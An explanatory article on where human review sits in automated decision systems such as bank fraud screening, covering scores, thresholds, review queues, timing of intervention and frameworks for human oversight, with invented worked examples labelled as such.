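# Human review in automated high-speed decision systems: where it sits, and what it can change once the decision has been made

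## How a case moves through an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that decides, wholly or largely, what happens to a particular person or transaction. Banks use such systems to approve or block payments, stock exchanges to match orders, and public agencies to work out who receives a benefit and how much. Some systems use machine-learning models, which infer patterns from past cases, while others apply fixed rules written by people. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both types.

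In nearly all of these systems, staff set limits in advance, review cases the software flags, or hear complaints afterwards. How much they can change depends on whether they act before or after the decision takes effect. A bank transfer illustrates when that happens.

### One transfer, from order to review

Suppose a customer of a bank in the euro area sends €4,800 by ordinary transfer to an account she has never paid before, at nine in the evening, from a phone she bought last week. The example is invented, but the order of events is typical. The bank's software first gathers the amount, the payee's account number, the age of the customer's account, her usual payments and details of the device. European Union rules for euro transfers also require the bank to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before she authorises the payment, and to warn her if it doesn't. She can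 still go ahead after a warning.

Rules and a model then turn the data into a score, a number that represents how likely or how serious something is. Here one rule adds 20 points because the payee is new, another adds 15 because the phone is new, and a model trained on earlier frauds adds 39, for a total of 74 out of 100.

A threshold is the score or amount at which the bank treats a case differently. This bank passes anything below 70, holds scores from 70 to 89 for a member of staff to review, and refuses anything higher. The transfer falls in the middle range, so it is held. If the customer had used her old phone, it would have scored 59 and gone through without review.

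Routing is the rule that determines whether a case is automatically accepted, refused or closed, or is sent to a queue for people. Different firms can handle scoring and routing. Visa, the card network, scores card payments and shares the score with the cardholder's bank. Visa's *AI-Driven Risk Management* (2025) describes scores feeding into a rule-based strategy. One bank could therefore stop a payment that scores 74 while another lets it through.

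The outcome takes effect when it changes something in the world, which for a transfer is when the payee can use the money. If the customer had chosen an instant payment, EU law would have given the two banks ten seconds to deliver it, which is realistically too short for a review queue. Once the payee has the money, the customer's bank can no longer refuse to send it, but it can ask for the money back and sometimes gets it.

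In the example, a member of the fraud team reviews the held transfer, phones the customer and releases it. A person may look at the transfer again, because banks also run anti-money-laundering software, usually later and on weeks of an account's activity at once, and this software produces alerts. An alert is the record a monitoring system creates when activity matches a rule or exceeds a threshold. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a rule for sums just below that amount might produce an alert after five cash deposits of $9,500 in one week.

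FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspected financial crime, describes the stages of handling an alert. The institution runs a monitoring system, which can range from manual review to full automation. Staff check each alert and discard those that point to no real risk. They gather information on the rest and assemble cases. A reviewer then decides whether each case warrants a suspicious activity report, which financial firms must send to the authorities when they suspect a crime. Staff either record why a report is not warranted or draft one and file it within 30 days of first detecting the activity. None of these stages returns any money, and FinCEN acknowledges that real cases sometimes move back and forth between them.

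### Counting right and wrong answers

A system of this kind can err in two directions. A false positive is an honest case that the system flags, such as a grandmother's first payment to a new builder. A false negative is a bad case that the system lets through, such as a payment to a fraudster that looks like rent. Take 100,000 transfers, of which 100 are fraudulent, and suppose the system flags 1,000 (again, invented figures):

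| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

There are 920 false positives and 20 false negatives. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad, is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, is 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Recall, the share of truly bad cases that the system flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%.

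This system flags fewer than one honest transfer in a hundred, and its precision is only 8% mainly because the base rate of fraud is low. If fraud were ten times as common and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 800 frauds and about 912 honest transfers, and precision would rise to roughly 47%. When the target is rare, a reviewer can expect to spend most of the day clearing honest people, even if the model is fairly good.

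Figures for precision are scarce, and the available ones need careful interpretation. American financial institutions filed 2,335,559 original suspicious activity reports in 2019, plus 416,135 follow-ups on activity already reported. To estimate the work behind the original reports, FinCEN used a finding by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade body, that 42% of cases across 13 banks had ended in a report. That rate implies about 5.6 million cases, of which about 3.2 million ended in a decision not to file. FinCEN also applied the banks' rate to casinos and money transmitters because it had no better figure.

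The 42% is the share of cases that led to a report, which is related to precision but not the same. A report records a suspicion, and nobody has checked how many of the reported customers had committed a crime. The share for raw alerts must be lower, because cases exclude the alerts that staff dismissed as false positives. Recall can't be calculated from these figures, because that would require a count of the crimes that never set off an alert.

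### Machine time and human time

The fastest decisions are in trading. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that about ten firms on the derivatives exchange Eurex respond to a price update in under 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the most active products. The exchange's equipment accounts for at least 2,787 of those, which leaves the firm's machine about 43 nanoseconds. The fastest firms can start transmitting an order before the whole price message has arrived, so the stages of data, score and outcome begin to overlap. They can still divert the order in flight if the rest of the message makes it unwanted.

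Races between traders for the same stale price are slower, but not by enough for a person to notice. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that the most common race in London-listed shares lasts 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average in the table comes from a summary of their work, NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The card figure, from Visa's *Risk Essentials*, covers only the scoring of more than 500 attributes of a payment, not the time the request takes to travel to the cardholder's bank and back.

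The figures for the slow end of the process come from Britain, where a customer who disputes a payment first complains to the firm. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Time limits for businesses* gives the firm 15 days to consider a complaint about fraud or a payment. Under the rule set by the FCA, which regulates conduct in British finance, these are business days, and the firm can take 35 if it explains the delay. A customer who is still unhappy can go to the ombudsman. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) gives figures for the ombudsman's speed, but they leave out a large batch of stalled complaints about car-finance commission, which makes the service look somewhat faster than it is.

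| Process | Time | What the clock covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading order | under 2,830 nanoseconds | Fastest firms' response to a price update | Deutsche Börse |
| Race for one trade | 79 microseconds on average | Length of the race, FTSE 350 shares | NBER |
| Card authorisation | about 1 millisecond | Scoring step only | Visa |
| Instant euro payment | 10 seconds at most | Order received to money available | European Union |
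| Alert investigation | 20 minutes of work | Review of one assembled case | FinCEN |
| Complaint to the firm | 15 business days, at most 35 | Complaint received to final answer | FCA |
| Appeal to the ombudsman | 46% within 3 months, 77% within 6 | Case opened to case resolved | Financial Ombudsman Service |

FinCEN's twenty minutes is the least certain number here. It is an estimate that leaves out reading alerts and assembling cases, for which the bureau had no data. Adding the paperwork brings FinCEN's total to 1.98 hours for each report filed. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, the Bank Policy Institute asked the bureau to count the missing steps, which it called "very time and resource-intensive". Even twenty minutes is 120 times the limit for an instant payment, so a bank that wants a person to examine such a payment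 before the money moves has to refuse it or send it by a slower route.

### Who decided, when it took effect, and who answers for it

When an automated system produces a bad outcome, people arguing about it tend to treat who made the decision, when it took effect and who must answer for it as a single question. But one person may make the decision and another may have to answer for it, and the decision may be made and take effect on different days.

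Identifying the decision-maker requires splitting the process into stages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This separation works well for the €4,800 transfer, where the model made the prediction, the fraud officer made the decision, and the payment software executed it. Had the score been 59, no officer would have taken part. The decision would have come from comparing the score with a threshold that somebody at the bank had approved months earlier, with no particular customer in mind.

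The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wagner. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement is weak evidence on its own that they deferred to it, since an officer and a tool can both be right. It would be more useful to know how often officers noticed when the tool was wrong. Still, the EDPS's advice seems sound that where staff lean heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and supervise it accordingly.

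The EDPS says human involvement can matter most before an output takes effect, while an operator can still step in. The time available for this varies. If a bank decides in March to close an account in May, a reviewer has two months, whereas an instant payment leaves only seconds. An investigator who opens a file on Thursday about money that left on Tuesday is too late to stop that payment, but can still decide whether to report the customer or block the next payment.

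Responsibility often falls on an institution, whoever or whatever made the decision. If a bank in the euro area fails to offer the check on the payee's name and the money goes astray as a result, the bank must refund the customer, even if no employee saw the payment. Inside an organisation, it is easier to obscure who is responsible. The fraud officer may be the only person named in the record of the €4,800 transfer, although other people chose the cut-off that sent it to the queue and the number of staff on duty that evening. The EDPS warns against using a human reviewer in this way to deflect accountability for what the system does.

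### Passing a case is also a decision

The system produces an outcome even when it does not flag a case. In the worked example, 99,000 of the 100,000 transfers pass without a flag and the money is sent, which harms 20 customers. Refusals and alerts attract most of the attention because they leave traces.

British complaints offer indirect evidence about such cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 31,300 fraud and scam complaints in 2025 (MoneyAge, *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*), about 20,000 of them from people whom scammers had persuaded to authorise a payment that then went through. A complaint does not establish that the bank was at fault, and the totals do not separate payments that no system flagged from those that went ahead after a warning. They also leave out many victims who never complained. The Ombudsman attributes a 14% fall in these complaints in the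 year to March 2026 partly to new reimbursement rules, under which more people get their money back without complaining.

Activity that never triggers an alert is even harder to see. When a reviewer in an American bank examines a case and decides not to report it, staff record the reasons, which FinCEN estimates takes 25 minutes. When activity stays below the threshold, there is no alert, so no one reviews it or records a reason for leaving it alone. If the bank's rules cover cash deposits but not transfers abroad, every transfer abroad goes through without review, including those an investigator would have immediately found alarming. The bank's files contain a note of a telephone call about the customer with the new phone, but if she had used her old phone, there would have been only a log entry reading 59.

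## Four points at which a person can act

The fraud officer who phoned about the €4,800 transfer could still have stopped it. Whoever set the bank's cut-off at 70 had no say that evening, but the transfer waited for an officer because of that choice. People call both of these a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists also use the phrase for a person who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They sort the roles by cause instead, asking whether the system could have produced its output without the person.

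### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce any output without that person, a role they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system produces outputs by default but the person can prevent or change one, or change the process itself. They compare this role to a switch. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An officer reviewing a payment is in the loop if the payment is held until she acts, and at most on the loop if it goes out anyway.

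This classification doesn't depend on how much thought goes into the approval. A clerk who has to click "approve" on 400 refunds a day, and reads none of them, is still in the loop. A supervisor who watches refunds go out and could stop any of them is on the loop, even on a day when she stops none. Baum and Laux think much of effective oversight consists of this kind of watching, which changes no outcome but would have caught a bad refund if there had been one. When the supervisor does stop a refund, she becomes a necessary cause of that outcome.

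They divide the on-the-loop role by when the person acts. In the synchronous mode, someone monitors the system as it runs and can step in immediately. In the asynchronous mode, someone reads the logs each day or week and adjusts how the system will behave from then on. In the anticipatory mode, someone sets constraints, authorisations or parameters before the system acts. With the in-the-loop role, that makes four positions, which have plainer names here:

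| Position | Baum and Laux's term | If the person does nothing | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required approval | In the loop | Nothing takes effect | This outcome |
| Live intervention | On the loop, synchronous | The outcome takes effect | This outcome, while there is still time |
| Later review | On the loop, asynchronous | The outcome stands | Future outcomes |
| Advance limit-setting | On the loop, anticipatory | The system runs under its existing limits | The range of outcomes the system can produce |

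Later review is slightly broader than Baum and Laux's asynchronous mode, in which a reviewer changes parameters or orders retraining. A later reviewer may also refund a customer or restore a benefit. That repairs some of the damage, although the customer was without the money in the meantime.

These definitions fit a system that routes cases only if each route is treated as a separate process. The fraud officer in the example is not in the loop for the bank's process as a whole, since most transfers go out without her. She is not on the loop either, because that would require every case to reach an outcome by default, and the held transfers wait. If the held transfers count as their own process, she is a gate in it. A small software setting can make her a switch instead. If the bank automatically refuses any transfer that has waited 24 hours, doing nothing produces a refusal. The customer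 would probably not notice the difference, since the money still won't move without the officer.

The point at which a person acts also affects what they can notice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of one step. An operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

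Baum and Laux also distinguish between two ways a person can reach a judgment. In complementary intelligence, the person could have reached the same judgment without the machine. Their example is a judge who considers a reoffending score alongside the law and the facts of the case. In hybrid intelligence, the content of the judgment depends on the machine. They describe an intensive-care clinician who can override a warning system, but whose sense of which patients are in danger has formed over months of working with its predictions. She may have lost some of the independence she needs to correct the system well. The difference is one of degree, and it applies at all four positions. A fraud officer who phones the customer obtains evidence that the score did not contain, whereas one who rereads the new-payee and new-phone flags mostly reviews information the software has already used.

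### Before the outcome takes effect

In live intervention, a person can act before the outcome takes effect; in later review, they can't. Elapsed time is a poor guide to which of the two is happening. If a benefits agency recalculates 6,000 awards on Friday night and pays the new amounts on Tuesday morning, a caseworker who opens the file on Monday sees figures that are almost three days old, but she can still correct any of them before a claimant receives too little. Baum and Laux would call this synchronous "with latency", so it counts as live intervention. An analyst who looks at an instant euro payment 15 seconds after the order is doing later review, because the payee received the money within ten seconds.

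Baum and Laux's example, "decisions released only after batch review", does not specify whether release depends on the reviewer's approval. If Tuesday's payments cannot go out until the caseworker signs, the review is a required approval, by their rule that a mandatory sign-off is a gate. If the payments go out whether or not she has looked, she has a chance to intervene, and if she is ill on Monday, the agency pays 6,000 awards that nobody has checked. An outcome can also take effect in stages. If the agency posts its letters on Saturday, a claimant may give up a childcare place before the caseworker has opened the file.

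A chance to intervene can also be too short to use. Baum and Laux discuss a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct. They conclude that she is not meaningfully supervising the braking in real time. If she can adjust the system's sensitivity or trigger distance, however, she is setting limits in advance. The same reasoning applies to instant payments, where staff exert their real influence by choosing beforehand which payments the software will refuse.

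Baum and Laux don't say how long a usable window is, and no single figure would suit every job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list what this depends on in their multidisciplinary framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The person needs the authority and skill to act, a correct understanding of the situation, and information that arrives early enough, and the effort and frequency of intervening must be manageable. A window long enough for one case can therefore be too short for a queue. At FinCEN's estimate of 20 minutes per case, a one-hour veto window gives one investigator time to review three. If ten arrive together, seven go through unexamined, although the procedure gives her a veto over all of them. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

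### The break inside the levels-of-automation scale

Engineers have long described the division of work between people and machines with a ten-level scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 after studying remotely operated underwater robots. Most later authors use a condensed version from 2000, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the scale, shows what happens if the person does nothing.

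| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action |
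| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Action |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Action |

Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between level 5 and level 6, from approving an action to vetoing it, even though the step is no bigger than any other on the scale. Automation specialists call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military think tank, advises designers to consider management by consent, because it keeps the operator actively engaged, except where there is almost no time to act (JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*).

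Another break comes between levels 6 and 7, where the person loses the chance to stop the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which still matters because nobody can review an action they never hear about.

Condensing the scale also changed level 6. Johnson and colleagues show that in the 1978 version the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but by 2000 the human had "a restricted time to veto". A system that allows two seconds for a veto meets the later wording but not the earlier one. Johnson and colleagues also noted that the original table listed a function for approving an action but none for stopping it.

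Sheridan and Verplank limited their scale in its title to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they had not intended the scale as guidance for designers. It has no place for someone who sets a limit covering thousands of steps, but Sheridan's wider theory of supervisory control does. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) summarise that theory in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors, intervenes and learns for next time. Planning and teaching correspond to setting limits in advance, and learning corresponds to later review.

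### Which decision the person takes part in

At level 3 the computer narrows the options and the person chooses among them. Johnson and colleagues question whether the person really holds the power if she cannot know which options the computer left out. Investigators of suspicious activity similarly choose among the cases that monitoring software has flagged.

The American bank's rule produces an alert after five cash deposits of $9,500 in a week. When a customer makes five such deposits, the software raises an alert, and an investigator examines the account and decides to file a suspicious activity report. If the bank sends no report without her decision, she is in the loop for filing. When another customer makes only four, the software raises no alert, and the investigator has no part in that outcome, either as a gate or as a switch. Whoever wrote "five" into the rule, perhaps years earlier,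 came closest to deciding that case.

Whether the bank has a human in the loop for "reporting suspicious activity" depends on what counts as an output. An investigator is necessary for every output if only filed reports count, but nearly all outputs occur without her if decisions not to report count too. In the earlier example of 100,000 transfers, the bank could truthfully say that staff review every flagged transfer, but the 20 victims of missed frauds still wouldn't know why their transfers went through.

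Baum and Laux accept that their categories depend on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Their example car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless she overrides it, and brake in an emergency before she can react. The driver has a different role in each case. Johnson and colleagues had earlier argued that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Similarly, almost any process has a human in the loop if one looks only at the step where somebody clicks.

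Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe the problem this creates for European data protection law. An early automated stage can rule out an outcome before any person is involved, and people who focus on the final step may overlook it. An organisation may also give most people adequate human input while fully automating the decision for a subset of them. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators will easily find consistent rules for such cases. Describing a system accurately is easier than regulating it, as long as the description names the output as well as the person. At the same bank, for example, an investigator may decide whether to file each report while nobody examines a transaction that raises no alert.

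### Whether setting limits counts as oversight

On the ten-level scale, human control shrinks as automation grows. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejected this trade-off and argued that designers should seek high levels of both human control and automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates his case and adds that too much human control has its own risks. Setting limits in advance seems to allow both, since the software handles every case and people decide what it may do. But every design choice constrains what software does later, so if choosing a threshold counts as oversight, it is not obvious why writing the program would not count too.

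Baum and Laux give three conditions that together separate the two. The choice has to concern a decision process while the system is operating. It has to be made for a particular setting, not for the system's behaviour in general. Most importantly, people must be able to inspect what the system does and revise the choice. If nobody can revisit it during the system's life, they class it as design.

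A fraud manager who lowers the cut-off from 70 to 65 after studying the frauds missed in March meets all three conditions. A software company's engineer who chose the type of model before any bank had bought it does not. A cut-off that somebody approved in 2021 and nobody has examined since arguably meets the conditions, because the bank could revise it. But Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene. Nobody is doing that here, so on their account the cut-off has no human overseer.

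Gaube and colleagues also count recalibrating, retraining and redesigning a system as interventions, provided somebody is monitoring it. Baum and Laux co-wrote the paper, so this is not independent support.

None of this helps a customer whose money has already gone. If a fraudulent transfer scores 59 and goes through, lowering the cut-off to 55 next month will not recover the money. Baum and Laux concede this, but reply that setting limits is a different kind of control. Only the synchronous mode, one of their three on-the-loop modes, lets a person change a particular decision. A reviewer asks whether a decision was acceptable, while someone setting limits asks whether the range of decisions open to the system is adequately constrained.

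That reply explains what limit-setting is for, but it doesn't show that people should accept it in place of protection in their own case. Baum and Laux's later paper with Kiener and Langer makes a better argument, that some harms cannot be seen in any single case. It describes an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week they fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Approving the refusals one at a time would not reveal the problem. She has to tell the agent beforehand that supervising students matters, and then review the whole week's refusals. Similarly, a bank's rule against large first payments from new phones could be defensible in each case but mainly affect people who have recently arrived in the country.

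The instructions Baum and colleagues have in mind include escalation triggers, conditions under which the system must hand a case to a person, so they do not intend limits to replace live intervention. Limits can therefore rescue an individual indirectly, as the cut-off of 70 did by sending the €4,800 transfer to an officer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) combines limits and live intervention in a software design for AI agents. The software enforces a preset "behavioral envelope" while the agents work, and pauses at set checkpoints until a person gives permission or other input. The objection still holds for cases that meet none of the triggers, including those that nobody thought of when writing the limits.

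For limit-setting to work as oversight, Baum and colleagues say, people must repeatedly specify what the system may do, let it run, and inspect the results. They set three requirements for the technology:

- People can express the reasons behind the limits, including exceptions. A closed list of rules is not enough, even if it gives the right results.
- People can read what the system did against those reasons. A million machine-readable justifications would fail this test.
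- Revisions reach the running system promptly, so that the next inspection doesn't examine behaviour from before the change.

This standard is demanding. A cut-off of 70 with no recorded reason would not meet it, even if 70 happened to be a good choice. The paper concludes that organisations should put off using a high-risk AI agent that cannot meet the requirements.

Baum and colleagues also argue that people who set limits must answer for harm they could not have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what she did. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The person then owes an explanation, but she deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This is a reasonable basis for demanding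 answers, but it does not show whether the limits prevented any harm. It also applies imperfectly to banks, where one team may propose a threshold, a committee approve it and another team examine the results. The argument concerns one person directing AI agents, and Baum and colleagues say that it needs further work before it covers an institution.

Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that this paperwork could create an illusion of control. An organisation can document its limits and hold regular inspections without changing anything the system does. They say their requirements make such a pretence easier to identify but do not prevent it. A useful check on a bank's threshold is whether anyone has ever moved it because of what an inspection found.

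## How thresholds and staffing decide which cases people see

At the bank that held the €4,800 transfer, the cut-offs of 70 and 90 determine which customers' cases a person will review. They also determine how much work the fraud team gets, and a team that can't keep up may open a case only after the money has gone.

### A million transactions and five thousand reviews

A larger invented bank handles 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 1,000 are bad. It refuses nothing automatically, so a single threshold separates the transactions that pass from those that become alerts. At the first setting, the software flags 80% of the bad transactions and 1% of the good ones, which produces 10,790 alerts. Staff can review only about 5,000, so the bank raises the threshold until the software flags 60% of the bad transactions and 0.44% of the good ones.

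| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transactions flagged | 800 | 600 |
| Good transactions flagged | 9,990 | 4,396 |
| Total alerts | 10,790 | 4,996 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| Bad transactions nobody sees | 200 | 400 |
| Caught if reviewers are perfect | 800, with enough staff | 600 |
| Caught if reviewers spot 80% | 640, with enough staff | 480 |

Precision improves, so a manager who watched only that figure would think the system had got better, but the number of bad transactions that no one sees has doubled. Reviewers can catch at most 600 of the 1,000 bad transactions, however careful they are. If they recognise 80% of the bad transactions they see, they catch 480.

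Raising the threshold is still better than keeping the lower one and reviewing an arbitrary subset of the alerts. If staff picked 5,000 of the 10,790 alerts at random, they would see only about 371 bad transactions. About one in 29 of the 5,794 alerts that the higher threshold removes involves a bad transaction, compared with one in eight of those that remain.

### The two-threshold rule

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse the general version of this policy. Each case has a score p between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the case is positive (here, bad). Software marks a case negative if its score is below a lower threshold L, and positive if its score is at or above an upper threshold U. Cases in between go to a person. Assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities and the reviewers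 make no mistakes, the expected results are:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected false positives | FP = sum of (1 − p) over cases with p ≥ U |
| Expected false negatives | FN = sum of p over cases with p < L |
| Review load | H = number of cases with L ≤ p < U |

For example, a hundred automatic positives that each score 0.95 add five expected false positives. Cases sent to a person add work but no errors.

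An organisation that can carry out at most B reviews then looks for the thresholds that give the best result while keeping H at or below B. Muric and Minton's main formula measures the result by the expected number of bad cases caught, which is the sum of p over all cases with p ≥ L. This is a poor goal on its own because false positives don't count against it. A bank could reach the maximum with no reviewers by refusing every payment. Muric and Minton also allow an organisation to count all correct decisions, which solves the problem by making the task to minimise FP + FN within the limit of B reviews.

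To prevent the most errors, staff should review the cases that score closest to 0.5. If a score p is the probability that the answer is yes, software that picks the likelier answer is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect review would therefore prevent an average of 0.5 errors per case at a score of 0.5, but only 0.05 at a score of 0.95.

In fraud, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as refusing an honest payment. Passing and refusing a payment then have the same expected cost when p, the probability of fraud, is 1/21, or about 5%, and a review is worth most at that score. Muric and Minton leave unequal costs to future work, but this adjustment shows why a sensible fraud queue can consist mostly of honest customers.

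To find out how much a given amount of review achieves, they simulated batches of 10,000 cases. They drew the scores from a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated near 0 and the other near 1, using one balanced mixture and two lopsided ones. They ran each of 900 pairs of thresholds 100 times. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

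In the balanced version, the best F1 was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases, and further review helped less and less. Precision rose sharply with a little review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually. Systems needed little review when most scores were near 1 and much more when most were near 0.

The simulation figures don't transfer to fraud, because even in the simulation with the fewest positives, about a third of cases are positive, compared with one in a thousand at the invented bank. A 20% review budget at the bank would mean 200,000 reviews a day. But the bank's figures also show diminishing returns, since the first 4,996 alerts contain 600 bad transactions and the next 5,794 contain only 200.

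Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's software for matching records that refer to the same thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to people, but they had no correct answers to check against. Their calculation assumed that the software's scores were accurate, so software that was confidently wrong would have produced an equally good result.

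### When the scores or the reviewers are wrong

A score is calibrated if it matches the true frequency, so that 95% of cases scoring 0.95 are positive. At the invented bank's lower threshold, 989,210 transactions pass, and 200 of them (about 0.02%) are fraudulent. If their scores average 0.01%, the formula for false negatives predicts only 99 missed frauds. Reviewers never see these transactions, so the bank would have to sample them to discover the error.

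Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show how much poor calibration can matter. They had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, a rule that took the scores at face value incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best of the methods that learned the models' real accuracy from experts' answers.

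Calibration can also deteriorate as fraudsters change their methods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) finds that current scores and old confirmed outcomes cannot give a useful guarantee if the pattern of fraud may have changed in any way since. Its solution includes new audits of randomly chosen cases, which take up analysts' time. More auditing did not always increase the total work, presumably because good audit results can justify automating cases that staff would otherwise review.

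Assuming that reviewers are perfect implies that a person is at least as good as the software on every case, so a limited budget is the only reason to automate anything. Suppose instead that reviewers spot 80% of bad transactions, and that 450 of the bank's 500 highest-scoring transactions are bad. Reviewers would stop 360 of them. Automatic refusal would stop all 450, but it would also refuse 50 honest customers.

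Reviewers are probably better at catching some frauds than others. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts refuse 85% of flagged payments in which a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which a scammer has persuaded the victim to pay, because the victim authorises the payment. It also assumes that they wrongly refuse 3% of flagged honest payments. Nobody measured these rates. If they held, and all 600 flagged frauds were scams that persuaded the victim to pay, reviewers would stop 330 of them and refuse about 132 honest payments.

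If the bank kept the lower threshold and asked the same staff to review all 10,790 alerts, they would have to spot more than 60% of the 800 flagged frauds to beat the 480 they catch now. Whether they could depends on how well they cope with more than double the work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. In one example, it peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. The paper bases these curves on psychological research, not on measurements of any particular organisation's reviewers.

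### What happens as the queue fills

Alerts arrive unevenly, which daily totals don't show. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that the queue is stable when the number of cases sent to people, divided by the number all reviewers together can complete in the same time, is below 1. At the higher threshold, this ratio is 4,996 / 5,000, or 0.9992, so the bank barely meets the condition.

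Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

Average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

Here ρ is the ratio just described, s is the average time the team takes to complete one case, and c² measures how much review times vary. If the bank's team works round the clock and completes 5,000 alerts a day, it finishes one about every 17 seconds. At six minutes an alert, that takes about 21 people on duty at any time. With c² set to 1, the waits are:

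| Alerts per day | Share of capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50% | 17 seconds |
| 4,000 | 80% | about 1 minute |
| 4,500 | 90% | under 3 minutes |
| 4,950 | 99% | 29 minutes |
| 4,996 | 99.92% | 6 hours |
| 5,000 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

These long-run averages treat the team as one very fast worker, which overstates the wait when the team is lightly loaded. Waits do rise steeply near full capacity, however, and a bank that raises its threshold just far enough for alerts to match staff has no spare capacity for a busy afternoon. The baseline in *PixSim* leaves more spare capacity, with its six analysts busy about 80% of the time.

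The formula also shows why average review time alone is not enough to plan staffing. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. But a few errors escape review and return later as long repair jobs, which makes the time per task more variable. Tasks therefore wait longer than they would without the AI, unless the team was already using more than about 76% of its capacity.

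When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can complete them, the backlog keeps growing. If the bank had kept the lower threshold, 5,790 alerts a day would have gone unreviewed, and the backlog would have reached 40,530 after a week. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies Little's law, by which the expected wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per day. A new alert would have waited about eight days for review.

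If a case waits too long for a reviewer, the review comes too late to stop the decision from taking effect. For example, the bank might hold each flagged payment for two hours and then release it unless a reviewer stops it. At 4,500 alerts a day, a reviewer usually opens the case within minutes and can still refuse the payment. At 4,996 alerts a day, most payments are released before anyone looks at them. The bank could avoid this by holding every flagged payment until someone approves it, but then the 4,396 honest customers flagged each day would have to wait.

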